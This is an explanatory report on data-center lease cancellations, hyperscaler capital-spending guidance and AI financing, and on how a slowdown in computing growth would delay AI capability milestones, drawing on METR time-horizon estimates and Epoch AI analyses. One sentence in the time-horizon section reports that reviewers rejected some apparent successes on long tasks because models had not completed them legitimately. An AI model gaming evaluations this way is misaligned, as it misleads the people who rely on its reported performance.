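# Data-center lease cancellations and capital-spending guidance as signs of an AI slowdown

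## Who pays for AI computing and why forecasters watch the spending

Investors and forecasters watch data-center lease cancellations and cuts in capital-spending guidance, among other signals, for evidence that the growth of artificial intelligence (AI) is slowing. AI models run on specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of electricity, and a handful of companies pay for most of them. When one of those companies gives up a building or lowers its spending plans, it may expect less from AI than it did before. But the cause may also be a late power connection, a rival that wants the building more, or aging chips. Distinguishing between these causes requires some knowledge of who pays whom.

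### Builders, tenants and lenders

The biggest owners of AI chips are the hyperscalers, the cloud and internet companies that build huge data centers, namely Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and often Oracle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that these five owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Most of them rent chips to outside customers. Google and Meta also run large AI laboratories, and both use considerable capacity for older businesses, such as choosing which advertisements and posts people see. Epoch AI could not rank these uses by size, so a hyperscaler's total spending is not a reliable measure of its spending on the most advanced AI.

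Neoclouds are newer, smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, which they usually buy with debt. CoreWeave is the largest, with 850 megawatts of active capacity by Epoch AI's count. It competes with Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and dozens of others. Their customers include hyperscalers such as Microsoft, which rents capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers.

AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop the models but own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing together probably used less than half.

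Property developers and infrastructure funds also build data centers, often with borrowed money, and lease them to hyperscalers for long terms. In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, counts about $520 billion of hyperscalers' own bonds, some $250 billion of loans tied to particular projects, and $35 billion that specialist computing providers have borrowed against chips and other assets. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, adds perhaps $200 billion, a figure Hepp calls an estimate.

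Lenders' caution explains why the hyperscalers act as intermediaries between lenders and AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) argues in *Financing the AI Buildout* that they could not support borrowing on this scale alone. When they rent computing from Amazon or Microsoft, they in effect rely on those companies' creditworthiness. This arrangement has begun to change. Around the end of September 2026, Anthropic started signing its own leases, with partners who find the land and power and manage the buildings.

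### One dollar, from customer to chip

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). About 48 cents of each dollar a business paid to use its model, Claude, therefore went on computing.

Most of those 48 cents are rent. Someone else bought the hardware earlier, relying on a contract to rent it out. Anthropic's amended share prospectus of November 2026 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). About $70.7 billion of that falls due within 12 months of the end of September 2026. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity. Many of its customers, however, can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according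 to Kahn (*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

Once the cloud company has a contract, it can build. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt campus, which draws about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, costs $8.2 billion. That includes $2.2 billion (27%) for the building, $0.4 billion (5%) for substations and grid connections, and $5.6 billion (68%) for chips and other computing equipment. This works out to $41 billion per gigawatt, but estimates vary widely. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) gives $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt for a data center that serves users instead of training models, at September 2025 costs and without custom-designed chips.

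Cloud and internet companies often do not own the data centers they use. Meta sold 80% of its Hyperion project, a two-gigawatt data center, to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion of the roughly $30 billion cost. Meta will rent the site from 2029 on five four-year leases. It may leave at each renewal, but if the property then sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. Leaving a lease can therefore cost a company money, which headlines may not mention.

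Delivery and installation are the last steps. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to get from delivered hardware to paid use. Later that year, it said it needed only weeks. Grid capacity and permits can take several years. Spending on chips may therefore produce working computing capacity within a few months, but only if someone paid for land and power long before.

This money is easy to count twice. Hepp notes that a single long-term computing contract can appear as an unfilled order for the provider, a purchase commitment for the customer, and proof of future cash for a lender. Forlini reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, investors, customers and rivals. Some of what Anthropic pays them may therefore have started out as their own investment.

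### Capex, leases, commitments and guidance

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. The lifespans of these assets vary widely. According to figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), about 65% of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest went to data centers, which last seven to 40 years.

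A lease is a contract to rent someone else's asset. Accounting rules treat a long lease, called a finance lease, much like a purchase, and some companies include it in their capex. Companies record other leases as running costs over the years. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, explains in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) that by leasing from a separate vehicle, a hyperscaler swaps upfront capex for years of operating expenses and keeps most of the debt off its own balance sheet. So a company's capex can fall while its computing keeps growing, because it has started to rent what it used to build.

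A purchase commitment is a contract to buy equipment, energy or capacity later. These commitments are not yet capex, and their total can far exceed it. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun.

Capex guidance is a company's public statement of how much capex it expects in a coming period. Managers can revise it every quarter, whereas a purchase commitment binds the company to another party.

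Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and their guidance for the whole year adds up to $720 billion to $740 billion. Over the same 12 months, their combined free cash flow, the cash left over after capex, fell by 70% to about $62 billion. This makes lenders' willingness to fund them more important.

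### Spending as a cause and as a sign

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do nearly all the work of a human AI researcher. Forecasters usually spread their probability over a range of years instead of naming one date. Many start by estimating how fast the inputs to progress, such as computing and better algorithms, will grow. Spending matters to these forecasts in two ways.

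Capital spending contributes to AI progress because it buys computing. OpenAI's data-center capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, which is roughly a 17-fold increase in computing power after Epoch AI's adjustment for better chips. Hyperscalers' capital spending grew by about 70% in 2025, and the world's stock of AI computing about tripled. The link between the industry's spending and a leading laboratory's computing is fairly loose for now, since OpenAI grew faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the total, but that share cannot keep rising indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two laboratories that start with 20% of the world's AI computing and expand it a third faster than everyone else hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow little faster than the industry, so a general fall in spending would affect them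 much more directly.

Spending is also a sign of what informed people expect, because buyers must commit before they know how much AI will earn. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange computing years ahead of the revenue and plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes. A big order from such a buyer suggests that even its pessimistic projections are high. Lenders and shareholders also have money at stake, but they do not always agree. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) observed in *Financing the AI boom* that share prices had run far ahead of the pricing in debt markets. Spending is a limited sign of AI progress because all these people are betting on earnings. A lender can doubt that a data center will pay for itself and still think that AI will become extremely capable. Hepp recalls that the fiber-optic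 networks of the late 1990s became indispensable even though many of the financial structures behind their first owners did not survive.

The supply of computing and companies' expectations for AI can change separately. A two-year wait for a grid connection slows the growth of computing even if nobody's expectations have changed. Conversely, a company that lost faith in AI would still have to honour its contracts for chips, so its spending guidance could change well before the supply of computing did.

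### Five readings of a report

A report of a cancelled lease or a reduced budget has five possible explanations. The most serious is a genuine pullback, meaning a lasting fall in planned AI computing across the sector because buyers want less of it or can finance less of it. Van Nieuwerburgh describes one way this could begin. If demand for computing shrank, hyperscalers might move work from leased buildings into ones they own, leaving landlords and their lenders with the losses. Leases would then be among the first things cut, which is a fair reason to watch them.

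A false alarm is a signal that people read as a pullback but that was not followed by such a fall in spending. Nobody can be sure a signal is a false alarm until later spending figures come out. Until then, it is useful to ask whether a narrower explanation fits the facts.

One such explanation is that capacity moves from one company to another while the total stays about the same. In 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic. Anyone who watched only xAI would have seen it give up an enormous amount of computing. The equivalent for leases is a backfill, when another tenant takes the space the first one gave up.

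Delay means that the same computing arrives later than planned. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, gave this explanation in October 2026, when the company's quarterly capital spending came in below analysts' predictions. Hood said that other companies had been late in delivering capacity and that Microsoft still had "demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Executives have an obvious interest in preferring this explanation to a gloomier one, so it is more credible once the late capacity has arrived.

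An efficiency gain means that the same AI work needs less computing. Meta, for instance, expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Buyers might then order fewer chips, or they might use so much more AI that they order more. Efficiency is the hardest explanation to interpret, because even a real fall in spending need not slow AI down if each chip did more work.

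### The alarms, January 2025 to December 2026

- January 27, 2025: Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fall by 17% as investors react to low-cost models from DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory.
- February 2025: Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen report that Microsoft has cancelled some data-center leases in the United States.
- March 2025: TD Cowen reports that Microsoft has dropped further data-center projects in the United States and Europe.
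- July 2026: A Chinese laboratory releases a free model that comes close to the leading American systems, as Chicago Booth recounts.
- October 19, 2026: Microsoft confirms that it has left a British data-center deal with Nscale, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026).
- October 28, 2026: Microsoft lowers its capex guidance for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion.
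- October 29, 2026: Alphabet's shares fall by almost 13% after its quarterly results.
- November 5, 2026: Reuters reports that Microsoft will not use an option to more than double its lease with Nscale in Texas, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026).
- November 8, 2026: Microsoft is winding down its rental of AI computing from Oracle, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026).
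- Early December 2026: Some neocloud debt trades at distressed prices, low enough to imply a serious risk of default.

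## How much a fall in spending would slow AI progress

A cut in a data-center budget takes a long time to affect AI models. A company first has to buy chips and install them in a working data center, and then an AI laboratory has to get some of those chips and use them for research that produces a better model. At each step, someone can make up part of the loss.

### From a budget to a better model

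Capital spending measures what a company buys in a year, but AI progress depends on all the chips still running. Suppose a company has raised its chip purchases by 70% every year, about as fast as hyperscalers' capital spending grew in 2025. Its stock of chips also grows by 70% a year. If it freezes its purchases, the stock still grows by 41% in the next year and by 29% in the year after. Even if it halves its purchases, the stock grows by 21% in the first year. These figures ignore chips that wear out and improvements in new ones. So a fall in spending usually slows the growth of computing power, and only a very deep fall would make it shrink.

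How soon a spending cut leaves a company short of computing power depends on what it cuts. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year and that building a typical data center takes one to two years. A company that stops ordering chips for a finished building will have less computing power than planned within months. If it gives up a building site instead, it may not run short for two years, and it can reverse the decision in the meantime.

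The five largest AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a developer can keep expanding its share for a while by outbidding other users, even if the total grows slowly. According to Epoch AI, cloud companies often let customers reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips at a few days' notice. Larger amounts require long contracts and often new buildings.

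A laboratory divides its chips between serving customers and research compute, which it uses to train models and run experiments. It can change this division at short notice. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one calculation that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute goes to training and the rest to experiments. A laboratory in that position could make its training runs much larger without buying more chips. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that laboratories could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years in this way, even if their total computing grew more slowly. But they would have fewer chips left for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

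Outsiders can rarely see how a laboratory divides its chips between research and other uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish this, along with how much of their research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents. Until more laboratories do so, a forecaster who knows a company's budget has to guess how much of it goes to research.

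The last step, from research compute to a more capable model, takes at least months because a laboratory has to try out ideas, train the model and test it. It is harder to say how much more capable the extra compute makes the model, which Whitfill and colleagues try to estimate.

### A model that ties progress to computing

Their measure of capability comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a stated reliability. METR expects a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear criteria for success, so a two-hour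 time horizon does not mean that AI can do any two-hour office task.

Whitfill and colleagues begin with two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is the computing used to train the model, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. If better algorithms double A, a laboratory gets the same result from half the computing. F can be almost any smooth function.

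The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the computing used for experiments, and β and λ are positive numbers. More experiments bring faster improvement. A positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. Economists use the same equation for the growth of ideas in general, usually with researchers in place of computing.

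Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate can hold steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, and that happens when algorithms grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental computing. Putting this into the first equation, and assuming that training and experiments keep their shares of research compute, gives

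growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where ε is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Both time horizons and computing had grown at steady rates up to 2025, so Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε is constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons. They estimate ε at about 0.45 and use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The two together give a multiplier of about 0.9. This fits their observation that OpenAI's computing and time horizons had risen at almost the same rate.

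Whitfill and colleagues looked for separate evidence that ε is constant, because any two quantities that both grow steadily will look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. They compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ greatly in training compute but hardly at all in algorithms. If ε is constant, a graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope for both families.

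Across 30 data points and a roughly 10,000-fold range of computing, a single slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks (an R-squared of 0.906). Meta had trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which is not the most efficient use of computing. When Whitfill and colleagues corrected for inefficiency of this kind, the R-squared rose to 0.949.

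This is decent evidence for one part of the model. Whitfill and colleagues do not call it decisive, since it rests on two families and they inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The line also flattened slightly at the top, so extra computing may help less as models grow. The evidence does not test the second equation, which contains the more doubtful assumption that experiments depend on chips alone.

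Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In those projections, computing grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years, because more of the progress needed to reach this harder milestone would fall in the period of slower growth. When they assumed that the returns to computing decline, as the flattening suggests they might, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

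### What happens if computing grows half as fast

These dates are already outdated because the paper used a doubling time of seven months for time horizons, and METR has since measured faster growth. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days for the period since 2019, but at 130.8 days from 2023 onwards. By October 2026, its estimate for the later period was about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

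The starting point of 16 hours is less certain. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few long tasks. Metavert adds that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the models had not completed them legitimately. METR had published no time horizons for several newer models. Sixteen hours is therefore a convenient starting point, but the best models of December 2026 may well be past it.

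The table shows how long the time horizon at 50% reliability would take to grow from 16 hours to a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours). Halving the growth of computing means, for example, that computing doubles every year instead of quadrupling. The time horizon would then double every 258 days instead of every 129.

| Milestone | Trend continues | Computing growth halves at once | Computing growth halves after two years |
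|---|---|---|---|
| One-month tasks | 14 months | 29 months | 14 months |
| One-year tasks | 30 months | 59 months | 35 months |

An immediate slowdown in computing would double the wait for an AI milestone, but a cut in spending hardly ever slows computing immediately, because the industry has already paid for much of the next two years' capacity. If the slowdown comes two years after the cut, AI becomes able to do month-long tasks on schedule and year-long tasks about five months late. How much a cut delays a milestone therefore depends largely on how close that milestone is. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 should care much less about cancelled data-center projects than someone who expects it in 2035.

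The same reasoning would remove the four-year delay that the paper forecasts for one-month tasks. Starting from 16-hour tasks in May 2026, the faster trend reaches one-month tasks in the summer of 2027, before the slowdown that OpenAI projected for about 2028. Later milestones would still be delayed.

The model also assumes that time horizons grow at a steady rate, but METR's figures show that their growth sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about METR's January 2026 update, links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Laboratories could expand this training very quickly while it used only a small part of their computing. The essay predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of the total. If so, the 129-day doubling time is too short for the later rows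 of any such table. Progress would also depend more on total computing, because laboratories could no longer speed it up by moving chips from one kind of training to another.

### Whether AI labor can make up for missing chips

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. In the model, doubling a laboratory's researchers without adding chips would not speed up its discoveries.

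They also estimated the effect if human researchers do matter. With labor given about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research, and staff growing 1.6 times a year as at OpenAI, halving the growth of computing would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. In the example above, AI would reach one-month tasks only slightly sooner, in 26 months instead of 29. But this calculation assumes that the supply of labor grows no faster than a company can hire, which could be wrong if AI does research.

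The best evidence that this has begun comes from Anthropic, where METR staff worked for eleven weeks from August to October 2026 and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and headcount. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, their central estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

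That guess is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The estimate also falls to 1.4 times when the evaluators include models from all developers.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why even a doubling of the pace of AI progress would imply an enormous contribution from AI. Capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing for experiments, and if labor and experiments matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or about four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas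 sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that labor would have to rise roughly tenfold and notes that Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

The appendix equation in Whitfill and colleagues' paper gives a rough idea of how this would change the effect of a fall in spending. If research compute grows fivefold a year and labor by 1.6 times, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by 44%, close to their own figure. If AI also multiplies labor by ten within the year, the slowdown is only about 27%. This second estimate overstates the contribution of AI labor, because it assumes that a one-year jump is a lasting trend and leaves out the chips that AI researchers need. A laboratory short of compute would have to choose between running experiments and running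 the AI agents that design them.

Others doubt that AI labor did so much. METR compared the speed-up with the growth of training compute, but a laboratory also uses compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute for experiments when they become more productive. Tadepalli uses Ryan Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Allowing for the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Anthropic's speed-up would then be partly due to spending, and a spending cut would undo that part.

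The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes a different cause for the faster improvement in Anthropic's models. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so they may not explain Anthropic's either. METR accepts that other factors probably contributed in late 2025, and it bases its 80% figure on the period since then, mostly on evidence that outsiders cannot see.

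In October 2026, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the work. Google attributed its new model's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment, Decrypt reported that month in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, which is what Whitfill and colleagues' model would predict. But by the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the leaders of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

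The two laboratories may differ, or they may measure different things. On this evidence, AI labor has probably made progress at Anthropic less dependent on computing power, though nobody outside the company can estimate well by how much. Progress still depends on computing power to some degree, because even Cotra's calculation treats training compute and experiments as separate inputs, and a laboratory that loses chips can do less of both.

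### Slower growth without any loss of confidence

Computing could also grow more slowly even if everyone remains enthusiastic about AI. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this could happen because of lead times, the time from planning a project to deploying the model it makes possible. A small laboratory can rent the computing it needs within days, but a larger one has to wait for chips, then for buildings, then for power plants, and eventually for new chip factories.

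| What the laboratory needs | Its investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Chips of its own | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data center | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
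| A new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From these estimates, Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. It also argued that because nobody knows what a thousandfold increase would earn, investors prefer to pay for a tenfold increase, see what the resulting models bring in, and then decide about the next. Longer lead times delay each decision, and the delays add up. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to push that back to around 2035.

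The size of the effect is quite uncertain. The article mostly uses an estimate of one year per tenfold increase, but it uses eight months in one passage and says four months is plausible. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, when a project of that size normally took up to two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money, and AI or robots might one day speed up construction.

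The part about investors has held up less well since then. By the autumn of 2026, Alphabet and Anthropic had each taken on commitments of more than $900 billion, without waiting for one round of spending to pay off before committing to the next. The prediction of physical delays has held up better, and Microsoft blamed late deliveries when its capital spending fell short of forecasts in October 2026. If hyperscalers' spending levels off in the next few years, a queue for power equipment or factory space could be enough to explain it. The effect on AI progress would be the same as if the companies had lost interest, because a laboratory cannot train models on chips that have not arrived.

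### What a crash would do

People worry most about a financial crash, and they disagree about how much it would slow AI. In a discussion with the writer Benjamin Todd, a reader of one of his essays argued that AI progress depends on exponential growth in computing and algorithms, which in turn depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. The reader thought AI was unusually fragile because a crash would disrupt both kinds of growth. By contrast, the reader said, Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 that it had no good way to invest, so a shortage of money would hardly have held back the iPhone.

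Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot, but doubted that a crash would necessarily cause such a fall. Past investment has already determined much of the growth in computing for the next couple of years, and by the time a cut took effect, better models might have brought investors back. This argument persuaded the reader that a spiral of lower investment and weaker models was less likely. Share prices can also fall without a matching fall in investment, because hyperscalers earn steady income from other businesses. Todd has become less confident of that point since he first wrote the essay, because companies have borrowed a larger share of the money they spend on computing and hyperscalers' capital spending has risen a great deal relative to their revenue.

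On a more optimistic view, a crash would mostly hurt cloud companies. A data center needs years of paying customers to recover its cost. If customers left, its owner would rent out the chips for little more than the cost of electricity and upkeep, just to earn some income from them. AI laboratories could then pay less for the compute they use for research and for serving their remaining users.

This argument has weakened as the laboratories have signed longer contracts. Anthropic must pay for much of its contracted capacity whether or not it uses it, so cheap chips elsewhere would not reduce that bill. A laboratory short of cash would be tempted to cut research before service to paying customers, since research brings in nothing this year. The laboratories also depend on the cloud companies for both investment and chips.

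The effect would depend largely on whether lenders or customers pulled back. Anthropic spent about half of its revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026, so its customers' payments could have covered that computing, though perhaps not its other costs and expansion. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. If that growth continued, a laboratory could keep expanding through a panic among lenders. But if its customers left, it would lose the income that pays for research just as outside money became scarce.

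The usual precedent is the telecommunications bust of 2001. In the late 1990s, companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, and many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling about every hundred days. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T and later at the University of Minnesota, found that it was doubling about once a year. The companies had built far too much, and two of the largest, Global Crossing and WorldCom, went bankrupt in 2002. Investors lost their money, but Odlyzko estimated in *Internet traffic growth* (2003) that traffic was still close to doubling every year.

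AI would probably not come through a bust so easily. A fiber-optic cable lasts for decades, and its owner can raise its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. Servers generally last about six years. The buildings and power connections would survive, but Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that they make up only about a third of the cost of a new campus.

Spare capacity also cannot sustain AI progress the way it sustained the growth of the internet. Internet traffic could double year after year in existing cables because companies had laid far more than anyone needed. In late 2026 Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply, so it would have spare chips only if customers left. A laboratory that took over those chips would get a one-time gain. If it doubled its research compute that way, Whitfill and colleagues' model implies roughly one extra doubling of its time horizon, equivalent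 to about four months of progress at the recent pace. To increase its compute further, it would need somebody to start buying chips again.

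## How data-center leases are cancelled, and what Microsoft's 2025 cancellations meant

A hyperscaler that expects to need less computing than it planned can save money most easily on unbuilt data centers. It has already paid for its chips and owes rent on the space it occupies, but it is usually also negotiating for sites that will open years later, and it can drop many of those at little cost. Most of the capacity that Microsoft gave up before the alarm of early 2025 was at future sites it was still negotiating for.

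### From first talks to handover

Hyperscalers usually lease a data center before it is finished. In mid-2025, tenants had already leased 73% of the eight gigawatts under construction in North America, according to JLL's *North America Data Center Report* (2025). Because so little finished space was vacant, virtually all the growth in demand came from leases on unfinished buildings.

A deal typically begins with a letter of intent, in which the tenant says it intends to lease or buy land or power at a site. Only some of these letters are binding, and a tenant that lets a non-binding one expire loses little more than its place in the queue. A statement of qualifications follows, which sets out the terms of the lease but is not itself a lease. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen found that close to 100% of these statements lead to signed leases, and that landlords take them as the signal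 to start construction, according to *Questions arise about reasons why Microsoft has cancelled data center lease plans*, a Network World article reposted by GIXtools. A tenant that backs out at this stage may owe nothing, but the landlord may already have started to build.

A signed lease commits the tenant to years of rent once the landlord hands over the finished building. To leave before then, the tenant generally has to pay the landlord, find a replacement tenant, or show that the landlord has broken the agreement, for example by delivering late. Cancelling over late delivery costs the tenant the least, and TD Cowen's analysts reported that Microsoft did this, citing delays to power and facilities (Broadband Breakfast, *Microsoft Scraps Multiple Data Center Leases*, 2025). After handover, the tenant installs its servers, so leaving also means moving them.

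Tenants also negotiate for more sites than they need. Bisnow's *Amazon The Latest Tech Giant To Pause Data Center Leasing* quotes Kevin Miller, who runs data centers for Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explaining in April 2025 that AWS considers several options for the same need and drops the rest once one wins on cost or speed. One planned data center can therefore produce several abandoned deals. A company reported to have "cancelled" a gigawatt may have let spare options lapse at no charge, or it may have broken contracts for buildings that a landlord has borrowed money to build.

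### How private talks become news

Companies rarely announce that they have given up a site. Investors mostly learn of it from channel checks, in which analysts privately question a company's landlords, suppliers and customers. An analyst who talks to enough landlords can find out which tenants have stopped signing leases, and if several landlords give the same account, it is probably right.

Channel checks are much less useful for finding out why a tenant left. A landlord sees only its own deal, and the tenant has no reason to explain its forecasts. TD Cowen's analysts admitted in February 2025 that they had learned less than they wanted about Microsoft's reasons, and stressed that their explanation was only an interpretation. The bank sent its note to clients and journalists obtained it, so the tentative explanation spread along with the facts.

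Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin (2025) write in *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* that their research firm, SemiAnalysis, told its clients about Microsoft's exits on December 17, 2024, two months before the headlines. They date the freeze on new leasing to the middle of 2024. Both dates precede the DeepSeek shock of January 2025, so the pullback reported in February was not a reaction to it.

### TD Cowen's February note

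On Friday, February 21, 2025, Michael Elias, Cooper Belanger and Gregory Williams of TD Cowen wrote that Microsoft had cancelled leases in the United States and was turning fewer statements of qualifications into leases. They said it had also moved a considerable part of its planned international spending to the United States. Bloomberg reported the note the following Monday in *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025). The table follows the list in Bisnow's *Microsoft Scraps Data Center Leases Amid Possible Oversupply*.

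| What Microsoft gave up | Amount | Had it signed a lease? |
|---|---|---|
| Leases with at least two landlords | "A couple of hundred" megawatts | Yes |
| Statements of qualifications that it did not turn into leases | Not given | No |
| Deals under negotiation | Several, each of more than 100 megawatts | No |
| Letters of intent for larger sites | More than 1 gigawatt | No |
| Land in major markets | At least five parcels | No, but it had the land under contract |

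Only the top row shows cancelled leases in the ordinary sense, and they amount to about two large data centers. The analysts could not tell whether Microsoft had dropped the unconverted statements or only delayed them.

Their first explanation was that Microsoft might have more capacity on the way than it needed. They took the abandoned land especially seriously, because a company buys land for growth many years ahead. Shares in Schneider Electric and Siemens Energy, which sell electrical equipment to data centers, fell in response to the report.

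Microsoft replied that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas but would still spend more than $80 billion that fiscal year. This was true but did not address the worry, because the fiscal year ended in June 2025 and the sites Microsoft had given up would have opened much later. Microsoft's capital spending includes finance leases, which it records when the landlord delivers the building. The company could therefore have expected little AI demand in 2028 and still spent the $80 billion on schedule.

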